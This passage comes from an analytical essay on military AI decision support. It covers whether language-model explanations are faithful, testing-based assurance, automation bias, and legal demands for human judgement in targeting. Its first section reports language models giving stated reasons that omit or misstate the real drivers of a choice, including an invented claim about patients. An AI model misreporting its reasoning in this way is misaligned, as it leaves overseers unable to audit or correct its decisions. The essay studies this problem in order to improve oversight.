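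Cohn and colleagues also suggest that the approach could extend to command decisions and rules of engagement. Their experiments covered only triage, where patients don't change their behaviour to defeat the medic. A wargame in which officers and a language model faced the same active opponent would be a closer test of command decisions.

### Is the written reason the real one?

A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any choice, so the justification may not reflect how the choice was made. For example, the software used by Hu and colleagues chooses which patient gets treated by a vote over ten answers, then shows the user one written explanation, picked at random from those that reached the winning answer. The model wrote that explanation before the vote, so the explanation can't include the effect of the opposing answers on the result. Hu and colleagues acknowledge "clear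 caveats" with explanations written by language models.

The usual test is to change one cue and keep everything else the same. Suppose the model diverts the patrol craft towards a boat, with the explanation that the boat sent no signal and was approaching the harbour. A tester changes only the boat's home port, and the model keeps the craft on course. If neither explanation mentions the port, both have left out a cue that affected the decision.

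One pair of answers isn't enough, because a model may answer the same question differently from run to run. If it diverts in 18 of 20 runs for one port and 7 of 20 for the other, the port almost certainly matters. If changing the port doesn't change the answer, the port may still matter in a closer case. The tester must also think of changing the port.

The instruction that steers the model is a cue that can change its decision. In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him. Without a target, the model treats the thief first because his injuries are worse. With a target of high moral desert, it treats the other person first and explains that this person has more "moral merit". The explanation named the value in the instruction, which is encouraging, but this is a single example from a demonstration.

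Hu and colleagues' example with the six soldiers is less reassuring. The model was instructed to be highly risk-averse, but its explanation omits this and presents the choice as the natural response to limited resources. The model also wrote that the medic will be treating "the most critical patients", although the scenario gives no information about which soldiers are worst hurt.

Researchers can check stated reasons on a larger scale with policy capturing. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) fits a statistical model to a language model's choices to find which attribute drove each one. In one set of cases, the options are a hospital's possible responses to a cyber attack, each described by six attributes. The language model chooses an option and names the most important attribute, and the researchers compare that attribute with the one the statistical model identified. If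 cost drove a choice but the language model named patient safety, the stated reason would fail the test.

A high score for decisions doesn't show that a model weighs cues as the decision-maker would. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares how language models weigh cues with how an organisation's own policy weighs them. In one of the fields it covers, models reached similar accuracy even though they differed greatly in how well they followed the policy's weighting. A model that scores 79% on triage cases may likewise be relying on cues that happen to correlate with the right ones, and it could fail when that correlation no longer holds.

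The trust experiments by Cohn and colleagues can't show whether medics care about this, because the participants saw decisions without explanations. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a design that could. Each participant met three AI advisers in eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser matched the participant's values in both its decision and its reasons, another only in its decision, and the third only in its reasons. Participants then chose which advisers they would consult, let draft a message, or let act for them. DARPA could run the same comparison with medics.

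### Two replies

Supporters of structured methods reply that a model's explanation is more likely to be faithful if the software has to use the steps the explanation describes. In *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the language model scores every option on every attribute and gives a written reason for each score. A fixed rule, rather than the model, then picks the option whose scores are closest to the target.

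Suppose an officer's target is 0.7 for keeping watch on the approach and 0.4 for investigating strangers. On these two values, the model scores "hold course" at 0.8 and 0.2, and "divert" at 0.2 and 0.9. The distances from the target are √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22 and √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71, so the craft holds its course, the closer option. An auditor can repeat this calculation, then try another officer's target with the same scores. With a target of 0.3 and 0.8, the craft would divert. The decision therefore depended on which officer's target was used, which is useful to know after an accident.

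The rule has an odd consequence if more of an attribute is simply better. With a target of 0.6 for saving lives, an option that scores 0.6 beats one that scores 0.9. The method makes the last step faithful, but the scores still come from the language model, and the reasons it writes for them could be as unfaithful as any others.

DecisionFlow gives a weaker guarantee because the language model also carries out the later steps. Chen and colleagues call its explanations faithful, but their checkers judged whether each step was accurate, not whether it caused the decision. In one error they list, the model calculated totals of 1.26 for one strategy and 1.17 for another, then declared the second strategy the best, so its calculation didn't determine its choice. Ordinary code that picks the larger number would prevent this particular mistake.

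Another reply is that a justification can be useful even if it didn't cause the decision. A lawyer who reads that the craft diverted because a silent boat was closing on the harbour can check the claim against the radar log and decide whether standing orders allow a diversion for that reason. A careful reader could spot the invented claim about "the most critical patients" without knowing how the model works. Organisations also find it worthwhile to ask people for their reasons, even though people may not have acted on the reasons they give.

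This reply works for a single decision but not for a pattern of decisions. The craft might divert 1,000 times in a year and give an acceptable justification every time, while choosing among many similar contacts based on the boats' home ports. To find this, an auditor would have to compare how the craft treated similar boats from different ports, including the ones it left alone.

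## The view that tested performance matters more than explanation

An auditor can test the software without any explanation from it, by comparing how the patrol craft treated similar boats from different ports. Some people would rely on tests for nearly everything. They think a navy should license a system based on how reliably it performs, much as regulators can approve a drug after good trials even if nobody fully understands how it works. They also think money spent on explanations would do more good if it paid for more tests.

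### Predicting a system without explaining it

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, makes the philosophical case for putting tested performance ahead of explanation. Explainable AI is research into making an AI system's behaviour understandable to people, and both the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross treat explainability as relevant to the responsible use of weapons. Wood replies that many autonomous weapons already in service contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile flies towards the radio signals of a radar station, and a ship's close-in defences pick out incoming missiles mainly by speed and heading. Wood argues that operators need to know when these weapons will work and when they won't, and that training can teach them this without making them engineers.

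Wood applies the same reasoning to systems that nobody can fully understand. If a drone is sent to map a network of tunnels, its operators can't predict which way it will turn, because they don't know what is down there, and they couldn't predict this for a soldier either. He thinks the useful question is whether they can predict what the drone will do when it meets a particular obstacle, and that rigorous testing under many conditions can give them a good idea.

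If the drone is unsupervised during its mission, nobody is there to read its explanations. An explanation written beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light in which the drone might meet an object. That would make it too long to use, and a shorter one could not be trusted. A supervisor who can intervene may have only seconds to read an explanation, and it may mislead her. Wood borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which an image-recognition program marked the parts of a dog photograph that were relevant to its classification. The marks supporting "Siberian husky" looked much like the marks supporting "transverse flute". Anyone who saw only the marks for "Siberian husky" would probably have concluded that the program was using sensible parts of the photograph.

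Wood instead wants a handler to train with one system and get to know it, as a soldier knows an assault dog. He can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy, but doubts that a written guide would let a stranger do it. An animal psychologist might explain Buddy's behaviour better than Wood can, yet predict it less well. He worries that explanations could lead commanders to think anyone with general training can take over any system.

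The comparison with a dog and its handler works better for the operator than for the auditor. An update can change software overnight, which doesn't happen to a dog, and a navy may run the same software on 500 craft. The handler's knowledge is also in her head, like the watch officer's knowledge of boats hauling nets, so an outsider can't inspect it. Wood still thinks designers and troubleshooters should get as much explanation as possible, and he relies on trained teams at least as much as on test results. He also assumes that developers act in good faith and look hard for problems, which an auditor has to check.

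### A target level of safety

Erik Theunissen and Brandon Suarez give an engineer's version of this argument in *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO book edited by Williams and Scharre. They warn that designers who start from how a person does a task may copy the person and overlook a better solution. For safety-critical systems, they would rather set the highest acceptable probability of a catastrophe, called the target level of safety, and judge designs by whether they meet it.

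Their example is automatic landing, with a target of one catastrophic accident in a billion landings (10⁻⁹). In one arrangement, the aircraft flies the approach by itself, but by a height of 100 feet the pilot has to decide, from what he can see of the runway, whether to continue. In the risk analysis, his decision counts as a tenfold reduction in risk. The automation is therefore allowed to fail dangerously once in 100 million landings, because 10⁻⁸ × 1/10 = 10⁻⁹. If the landing doesn't depend on his decision, the automation has to meet the 10⁻⁹ target by itself.

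On this view, a person and a machine can be judged by the same test results, whether or not the autopilot reasons as a pilot would or the pilot could explain his decision to land. Those results can also show when a machine should overrule a person. US F-16 fighters have a system that takes control if it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, even if the pilot is steering. According to Theunissen and Suarez, its first officially reported "save" on an operational mission came in November 2014, and more than 440 aircraft had it by February 2015. They justify the system's intervention by arguing that a crash would otherwise be so likely that the system contributes more to safety than the pilot does. They would even consider locking the pilot out of certain last-moment manoeuvres, if a mistaken override by the pilot had become more dangerous than letting the machine finish.

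Judging systems this way has several advantages. A test result covers the radar, the software and the operator together, whereas an explanation usually covers one decision by one part. A rival or a regulator can repeat the test. Armed forces already license people largely by examinations and exercises, without requiring a faithful account of how they think. Still, Theunissen and Suarez don't take this argument to its limit. Where there is time to think, they want a person to decide, because people can deal with the unexpected and use information the system lacks, such as a radio call from the other pilot.

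### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the navy wants to be 95% confident that its patrol craft makes a serious mistake in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of no serious mistakes in n independent encounters would be 0.999ⁿ. This drops below 5% when n reaches 2,995, so the navy needs about 3,000 encounters without a serious mistake. A craft that meets four unidentified contacts a night would take just over two years to reach that number. If it makes one serious mistake, the navy needs about 4,740 encounters in total.

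As a rule of thumb, the number of faultless trials needed to demonstrate a failure rate is 3 divided by that rate. Demonstrating the landing target of 10⁻⁹ would take 3 billion faultless landings, and even the relaxed target of 10⁻⁸ would take 300 million.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. The navy may learn little more from three thousand runs against the same boat on the same calm night than from one. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the software changes, although engineers can sometimes show that most of the old evidence still applies after a small change.

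Simulation can speed up testing. At one simulated landing a second, 3 billion landings would take one computer about 95 years, but 1,000 computers could finish in five weeks. Theunissen and Suarez point out that only a function without a human operator can run faster than real time. Tests that include a pilot have to go at the pilot's speed. Removing the pilot makes the landing requirement ten times stricter but the testing far quicker, which could tempt a manufacturer to do it for the wrong reason. A simulator also contains only what its programmers put in, so a billion simulated patrols won't include an upturned hull if none of them thought of one.

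Aircraft makers rely on redundancy as well as counting. If each of two channels fails once in about 32,000 landings, and the failures are independent, both will fail together about once in a billion. Each channel then needs only about 95,000 faultless trials. The calculation depends on that independence, which is why Theunissen and Suarez mention dissimilar designs alongside duplicate ones. Two copies of a neural network will make the same mistake on the same picture, and two different networks trained on the same photographs may often do so too. To argue that their failures are independent, engineers need some idea of why each network fails, so explanations are useful even to someone who cares only about performance.

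### Counting failures when people disagree about them

Everyone would call a crashed aircraft a failure, but people could disagree about whether the patrol craft has failed if it diverts to a fishing boat in no danger and a second boat slips into the harbour. The officer and her commander disagreed in the KEEL example about how much an unwatched approach matters, so they would report different failure rates from the same test.

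Theunissen and Suarez describe a similar problem in aviation. Pilots have to stay "well clear" of other aircraft, and for a long time nobody had defined this in numbers. A pilot can use judgement, but designers who want a machine to do the same job need a definition they can test. In August 2014 a US government-funded group proposed one, and in September the Federal Aviation Administration suggested changing it. People still had to use judgement, but a few of them did so once, for everybody, and testers could then count how often an aircraft came too close. Agreeing on a definition was easier than it would be for the patrol craft, because everyone in the air wants to avoid a collision, whereas the patrol craft has to weigh leaving a harbour unwatched against leaving a boat unexamined, which are different kinds of loss.

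Even so, people who disagree about the best decision can usually agree on what happened. The navy could report missed smugglers and unwatched hours separately. Suppose one program misses 4 smugglers in a year and leaves the approach unwatched for 300 hours, while another misses 6 and leaves it unwatched for 180. The navy must then decide whether catching two more smugglers is worth 120 more unwatched hours. The officer and the commander may still answer differently, but that is the question they should be debating. Both would rate a program as worse if it missed more smugglers and also left the approach unwatched for longer.

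Finding out what the craft missed is the hard part. Nobody boards the boats it ignores, so a smuggler who gets through looks the same in the records as an innocent yacht. To estimate how many smugglers the craft had let past, the navy would have to inspect a random sample of the boats it ignored.

Testers can also count near misses and violations of fixed limits, such as crossing a forbidden border. Near misses are more common than accidents, so measuring how often they happen takes fewer trials. In January 1992 the crew of an Airbus A320 flew into a hillside after apparently setting a steep vertical speed when they meant to set a gentle angle of descent. Theunissen and Suarez report that pilots of the same type had made this mistake in at least six earlier incidents. Counting those incidents could have revealed the danger before the crash.

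If one near miss in ten becomes an accident, the navy can show that accidents happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters by showing that near misses happen in fewer than 1 in 1,000. That takes 3,000 trials instead of 30,000. But the ratio from crewed boats may not hold for uncrewed ones, because the crew may have kept the other nine near misses from becoming accidents.

In war, unlike in landing an airliner, opponents try to make the system fail. In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) consider a weapon that selects people by their faces, posture or movements. They expect it to encourage disguise, camouflage and decoys. They also ask whether it could recognise that someone was wounded or surrendering, and note that getting the detailed data needed to test such things takes time and money.

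A failure rate measured on a test range can mean very little against an opponent who looks for the system's weaknesses. Suppose the patrol craft misjudges only 1 boat in 1,000, and every one of those boats carries its cargo in the same unusual way. The craft might pass its 3,000 trials with a little luck, or fail them narrowly. Once the smugglers discover the pattern, they will all load their boats that way, and the craft could miss nearly every one. The navy should pay a team to hunt for such tricks first, but the result will depend on how clever the team is, so nobody can turn it into a neat probability.

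The parts of a weapon depend on each other, and an error in one can spread to the rest, so Conn and colleagues would not rely on testing the finished weapon as a single unit. They propose that developers list every autonomous capability in a system, its known risks, how it may interact with the others, and who is responsible at each stage from design to deployment. A reviewer could use the list to decide what to test, and an investigator could use it to find out whom to ask when a test had missed something.

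### Relying on a person to catch the error

The tenfold credit for the pilot depends on him noticing when something is wrong. Automation bias can undermine this in two ways. An operator may fail to act because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission) or follow advice that is wrong (an error of commission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to take it.

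It can be hard to agree on whether people trusted a machine too much or too little. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Wood blames a failure of teamwork between people and machines, and quotes an account that mentions overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system and a poor interface. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. If they are right, telling the crew to be more sceptical of their computer would have made things worse.

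Good test results may weaken the human check. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If software errs on one contact in 1,000, an operator who sees four contacts a night will meet a mistake about once every eight months, and by then she may well have stopped looking for one.

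So the navy should measure how many mistakes its operators catch. If they catch 29 planted mistakes in a row, it can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of mistakes, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. But 29 mistakes in a week of exercises would keep operators more alert than the real rate of 1 in 1,000 would. Planting 29 mistakes at the real rate would take 29,000 contacts.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten scored rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied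 whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been tested extensively or was still being tested, and whether the advice was correct.

The researchers expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. With other factors held at their averages, the chance that a person changed an answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle of the scale and 16% for those with the most. This fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. But the figures include changes made after good advice, so they measure how much the AI influenced people and only indirectly how often it misled them.

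Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university. For the main comparison they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
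| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, estimated for trials with wrong advice only | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Didn't switch when the AI was right, as a share of all trials analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and the difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of it. This is an encouraging sign that training can make human checks work, but it doesn't prove that training caused the difference. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, for a tiny amount of course credit.

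The last row probably overstates how often people rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues say they analysed only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets did five easier rounds each and got AI advice in about 44% of rounds, which makes about 519 trials with advice, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to include trials in which cadets had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The trials need to be recounted to check the conclusion that cadets were as averse to algorithms as everyone else.

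The cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. The matched public's rates were almost the same in both cases. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to the cadets. The experimenters had set the correctness of the advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right, and the cadets were responding to the label. Supporters of testing could take this response as a sign that trained people can use a test record to decide how far to rely on a system, but a navy that puts such labels on its software will have to make sure they are true.

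### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Neither aircraft experiment gave people any explanation of the advice. Much of the research on explanations goes back to a DARPA programme, from 2017 to 2021, that aimed to make AI models easier to understand without losing accuracy. Its 2021 retrospective, by David Gunning and colleagues, reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions and that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. It also found that the effort of interpreting an explanation could make users perform worse.

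A series of experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, published in 2021, is especially relevant to explicit models such as KEEL. About 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. Some could see how the model combined features such as size to reach its estimate, while others saw only the result. People who saw a simple, open model were better at predicting its estimates, but they didn't follow those estimates any more closely when they were good. People who could see inside the model were also worse at spotting and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. An operator with ten seconds to read a screen full of bars and wires may have the same trouble, though an auditor with a week to study it probably won't.

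In the same year, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on three sets of questions, using an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. That is a bad result for a safety check, because the operator is there to reject wrong answers.

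Other studies have found that explanations can help people judge when to rely on an AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of AI advice on tutoring, describes earlier work in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was unreliable. People were also more likely to question a decision when its written explanation conflicted with a visual one. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which highlighting only the parts of an explanation that matched the user's own reasoning increased agreement with the AI and reduced over-reliance on it. The form of the explanation evidently matters, and so does the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) presents a design that shows the AI's prediction and its explanation at separate stages, so that researchers can measure the effect of each. It concludes that different tasks may need different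 kinds of support, and that researchers should measure whether people recover from the AI's errors as well as how confident they feel. Many buyers will be tempted to measure only confidence, because it is easier to improve.

This evidence may have little bearing on a watch officer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, where workers earn more by hurrying, and asked them to judge matters they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of bias was much weaker in studies that gave specialists a task from their own work, and these included all four that found none. Professionals who care about the result may well check an AI's advice more carefully than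 the famous experiments suggest. But these specialists weren't necessarily working under time pressure, and an officer who is willing to check may not have time.

Theunissen and Suarez suggest showing the operator the consequences of each option instead of recommending one. They cite Pilot's Associate, a US programme begun in 1986 to build an electronic crew member. In critical situations, pilots mistrusted its advice if it differed from what they expected. For avoiding other aircraft, Theunissen and Suarez prefer a display that works out where each possible manoeuvre would lead and marks the ones that would bring the aircraft too close to another. The pilot chooses among the rest and doesn't need to understand why the computer would have picked one of them. On the patrol craft, a similar screen might show how long each course would leave the approach unwatched and how soon the craft could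 get back. The officer could check those figures against the chart, which she can't do with "DIVERT 0.71".

None of these researchers has run an experiment to test whether this would work better than an explanation. A navy could do so by giving watch officers recorded contacts, a few seconds to judge each one, and software that was occasionally wrong. Some officers would see only the recommendation. Others would also see either a faithful explanation, the software's true test record, or the display of options. The navy would count the software's mistakes that each group caught and the good advice it rejected. If officers caught 60% of mistakes with the recommendation alone and 75% with an explanation, about 150 mistakes in each group would normally be enough to show the difference, or somewhat more if each officer judged many contacts.

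## The view that some judgements must stay with a person

Some people would object to letting software decide whom a weapon may attack even if the navy ran that experiment and found that its software, checked by a watch officer, made fewer mistakes than any officer alone. They hold that the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, requires people to make certain judgements, and that a machine can't meet this requirement by making fewer mistakes.

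### What the law asks of people

Attackers must tell civilians from combatants and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. They must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The law doesn't set a numerical threshold for "excessive", so judging whether harm is excessive is a soft decision even when a commander knows exactly what a bomb will do.

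The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues for leaving these judgements to people in its observations at the front of *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report on military decision support that it commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel. It reasons that the law places duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack, and that only people can answer for a violation. Commanders may use software to estimate civilian harm, as they already do, but the ICRC insists that technical indicators can never replace a person's judgement of whether an attack is lawful.

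Even a complete decision record doesn't answer this objection. Suppose the patrol craft carried a gun and fired on a boat full of refugees. An auditor with every input and weight could replay the decision and show that the software scored the boat 62 against a threshold of 50. But a court can't question or punish software. The record helps only if it identifies somebody who chose the threshold, or who sent the craft there knowing what it might do.

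People who favour delegation can accept all of this. A ship's captain may have to answer for a grounding that happened while he was asleep, so being responsible for a decision doesn't always mean making it. The ICRC therefore also needs the premise that these decisions call for judgement in context. Whether harm is excessive depends on the facts of the particular attack, and those facts can change up to the moment of firing.

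This premise matters much more in a city than on an empty sea. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers point out in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* that the tests of civilian harm do not apply where there are no civilians. A weapon that is bad at recognising civilian objects might be lawful if it operates only underwater. Somebody still has to judge that the area is clear before sending the weapon there.

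The ICRC advises that users should do more than approve a system's output. They should be able to understand and challenge it, compare it with another source and take time to think. Relying on a single output to decide that an object is a lawful target would probably break the duty to assess all the available information. The ICRC also worries about software that merges several analyses, each of which once involved a person, into a single recommendation, because the last person left can then decide only whether to trust the system.

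Speed makes this worse. Holland Michel reports estimates that finding and analysing a target could take minutes instead of hours, or seconds instead of minutes. Armed forces want this speed. The ICRC replies that slowing down, or "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

Blanchard and Bruun show why a rule about the final decision may leave much of the problem unaddressed. Autonomous weapons act only while a mission is under way, but decision support can also help to set goals, draw up target lists and assess results. So an officer who approves a strike may be making the last of several judgements, after software has shaped the earlier ones. The main legal worry also differs, from whether users can foresee and control the effects of autonomous weapons to automation bias in legal assessments that use decision support.

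*Algorithmic fog of war* argues more narrowly against opaque models, which give up transparency for performance. The law has no specific rule against them, but commanders need to foresee roughly what a weapon will do, and investigators need to work out afterwards why it did it. The article concludes that AI with no degree of interpretability is "inconsistent with State obligations", although the abstract's wording is only that using it "could violate" the law. The milder wording is easier to defend, given Wood's argument that testing can make an unexplained system predictable. Testing is less useful to investigators, though, because they have to explain one particular attack.

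The article also warns against examining only the part of a weapon that selects targets. Software that positions the weapon or estimates its fuel can determine what it attacks, and the same perception software may be used for both navigation and target recognition. An auditor who asks only why the weapon fired could miss a fault that put it in the wrong place.

### What counts as control

Many people in this debate call for "meaningful human control", but they disagree about what it requires. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, describe two readings. Some think it requires a person in the loop at all times, while others think meaningful involvement in the decisions leading up to the weapon's activation can be enough.

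The operator who pressed "accept" when her screen showed "DIVERT 0.71" was in the loop, although she had no basis for a judgement. A commander, by contrast, might have studied the craft's test record, confined it to a small area for two hours and set it to fire only on boats that fire first. On the stricter reading, the operator has control and the commander doesn't, which seems the wrong way round. But the commander won't be there to notice if the craft mistakes a boat's distress flares for gunfire.

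A more useful measure might be how much can change between the last human judgement and the shot. Very little is likely to change when a ship's crew switches on a defensive gun for ten minutes against incoming missiles, but a drone that searches a town for two days can encounter a great deal of change.

An advance control directive makes the commander's earlier judgement explicit by stating what the machine may do and in which circumstances, much as a patient can record in advance which treatments to refuse. A directive for the patrol craft might forbid it to fire without approval under any circumstances, but allow it to divert without approval if the radio link fails, provided that the approach is unwatched for no more than an hour.

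The directive shows an auditor who made the decision and when, and provides a text to compare with what the craft did. It also suits systems that lose contact with their operators and so cannot get approval at the time. Zurek and colleagues mention a common view that this kind of delegation moves the human decision to an earlier point but does not remove it. The commander then has to know how reliable the system is, predict roughly how it will behave and consider what the enemy might do to mislead it.

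But a directive can cover only what its writer foresaw. Commanders have to keep checking their assumptions until the attack, and must not go ahead if a change has made those assumptions wrong. A directive therefore needs an expiry time, a boundary and a list of changes that suspend it, and even a good list may leave out the upturned hull. Keeley's point about "excessive" force applies here too, because a commander who doesn't define "excessive" in numbers leaves the hardest judgement to the software.

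### Turning targeting law into calculations

Zurek and colleagues tried to work out where a targeting system would need such numbers. They picked out the legal tests from the steps that NATO commanders follow before an attack. One part of their proposed system lists the possible attacks, predicts their results and scores them, perhaps using neural networks. The other part applies the legal tests with explicit rules that an auditor can read.

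The tests use two main quantities, the expected military advantage (A) and the expected civilian harm (H). In the clearer notation of Kwik and colleagues, with two further tests from the 2023 framework, they are:

- Choice of target: if several targets offer a similar A, choose the one with the lowest H. This comes from Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty.
- Proportionality: reject an attack if H/A is greater than a limit, p.
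- Minimisation: choose the option with the lowest H/A.
- Goals: reject an attack that falls short of the minimum values the commander has set.
- Treaties: reject an attack that uses a forbidden weapon or method.

Suppose a commander wants to stop the enemy from using a fuel depot near some houses. She sets p at 0.4 and requires an advantage of at least 50. The scores are invented.

| Option | A | H | H/A |
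|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb the depot by day | 80 | 40 | 0.50 |
| Bomb the depot at night | 60 | 12 | 0.20 |
| Block the road to it | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |

Bombing by day fails the proportionality test. Blocking the road has the lowest ratio, so it alone passes the minimisation test, but it doesn't reach the commander's minimum of 50, so no option passes every test. Under the framework, this means that no lawful attack can achieve her goals, although bombing at night seems to achieve them lawfully. Kwik and colleagues say that the law lets commanders reject a precaution that would sacrifice too much military advantage. If the software removed the options below 50 before looking for the lowest ratio, it would select bombing at night.

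Zurek and colleagues say that the tests can run in parallel, but in this example the result depends on their order. The mistake here only prevents an attack, but it shows that a programmer can change what the law appears to require without altering any individual test.

If bad weather rules out the night attack and the software applies the commander's minimum first, only the daytime attack is left. It is unlawful if p is 0.4 and lawful if p is 0.6. The law doesn't supply either figure, so a person has to choose one.

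People also have to supply less obvious values. Suppose the night attack's score of 12 combines a 90% chance of harm worth 2 with a 10% chance of harm worth 102, because families may be sheltering next door (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 102 = 12). The framework counts only results with a reasonable chance of happening, and somebody has to decide what chance is reasonable. A cut-off of 15% would remove the worse result and reduce the score to 1.8. Somebody also has to decide how close two targets' advantages must be to count as "similar". The 2023 version requires them to be equal, which would almost never happen with real scores.

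Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are the hardest part. Any commander would rather cause 5 civilian deaths than 10, but reasonable commanders may disagree about whether destroying a museum is worse than destroying a hotel with guests inside. The software could get its scores from a formula or from a model trained on examples that people had labelled. Training on labels is much like policy capturing, and would also copy any prejudice the labellers shared. The framework also assumes that software can recognise a lawful target. Zurek and colleagues accept that this may be very difficult, for example if the software has to tell whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting.

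The proportionality test printed in the 2023 article passes an attack if the military advantage is no greater than p times a civilian welfare score that falls as harm rises. If two attacks would cause the same harm, the one with the greater advantage is therefore more likely to fail. This looks like a slip, since the earlier paper has the comparison the right way round. A reader can spot the error because the rule is written down, but it still got into print, so the safety of a readable rule depends on how well people check it.

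Zurek and colleagues have a good reply to the complaint that these numbers are arbitrary. Human commanders probably couldn't say how much weight they gave each person either. The legal test is what a reasonable attacker would have decided in the same circumstances, so a commander can defend an attack by showing the advantage and harm he expected and arguing that the balance was reasonable.

Somebody could defend a p of 0.4 in the same way, but the commander judges one attack, while 0.4 would apply to every attack by every machine that used it, including attacks nobody had imagined. Zurek and colleagues leave open whether choosing such values, or labelling the training data, counts as human control. The framework therefore shows where human judgement would enter, but not that judgement made so early is enough.

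### Making a judgement and accounting for it

People in this debate often treat two demands as one, that a person must make the judgement and that a person must be able to account for it. A system can meet one demand without the other. An operator who approves thirty strikes an hour formally makes every judgement but may be unable to account for any of them. A commander who wrote a careful directive may be able to account for an attack that she never considered individually.

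The ICRC demands both that people can account for what a weapon did and that a person makes the decision to kill. *Algorithmic fog of war* is mainly about the first, so making a model interpretable would go a long way towards meeting its objection. Interpretability wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks that only a person may decide to kill.

There is wider agreement that someone must be accountable. Zurek and colleagues report a broad consensus that delegation never removes a commander's legal responsibility. But the ICRC accepts that decision support may make it harder to hold individuals criminally responsible. Prosecutors usually have to prove what the accused knew or intended, and a commander misled by an opaque system may truthfully say that he did not know it would attack a clinic.

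Part of the answer is to make the commander account for the decision to use the system. An investigator can ask whether the commander had read the test results, knew about earlier failures and had set limits on where the weapon could go. The commander can answer these questions even if nobody can explain the system's final calculation. A commander who can't answer them shouldn't have used the weapon.

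Requiring a person to make each judgement is harder to justify as a universal rule. It would rule out defences against missiles that arrive too quickly for a person to decide, and it adds little if the person merely approves what the software recommends. The requirement is much more convincing for attacks on people in places where civilians live. The software often has no field for the facts that matter there, and a person with enough time and an independent source of information has some chance of noticing them.

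### What military rules say

The law of armed conflict binds states whatever technology they use. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must also review the legality of new weapons, which is a kind of audit before use. After an attack, armed forces should assess the results, look for violations and prevent them from happening again. Zurek and colleagues infer that this requires some auditability and traceability, but the duty doesn't specify which data designers should store.

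The main US policy, the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons (*DoDD 3000.09*, 2023), requires rigorous testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every attack. According to a summary published by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt. Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the experiments with aircraft pictures, presented the directive as a Pentagon official. He told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

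The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand. It also applies the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for auditable methods, data sources and design documents. These provisions would help an auditor see how a contractor built a weapon, but they don't clearly require a record of each decision the weapon makes.

The directive binds the department, but the department can change it without asking Congress. It also excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so it probably doesn't cover software that only recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Including it would close an important gap, because such software may influence far more attacks than any one drone.

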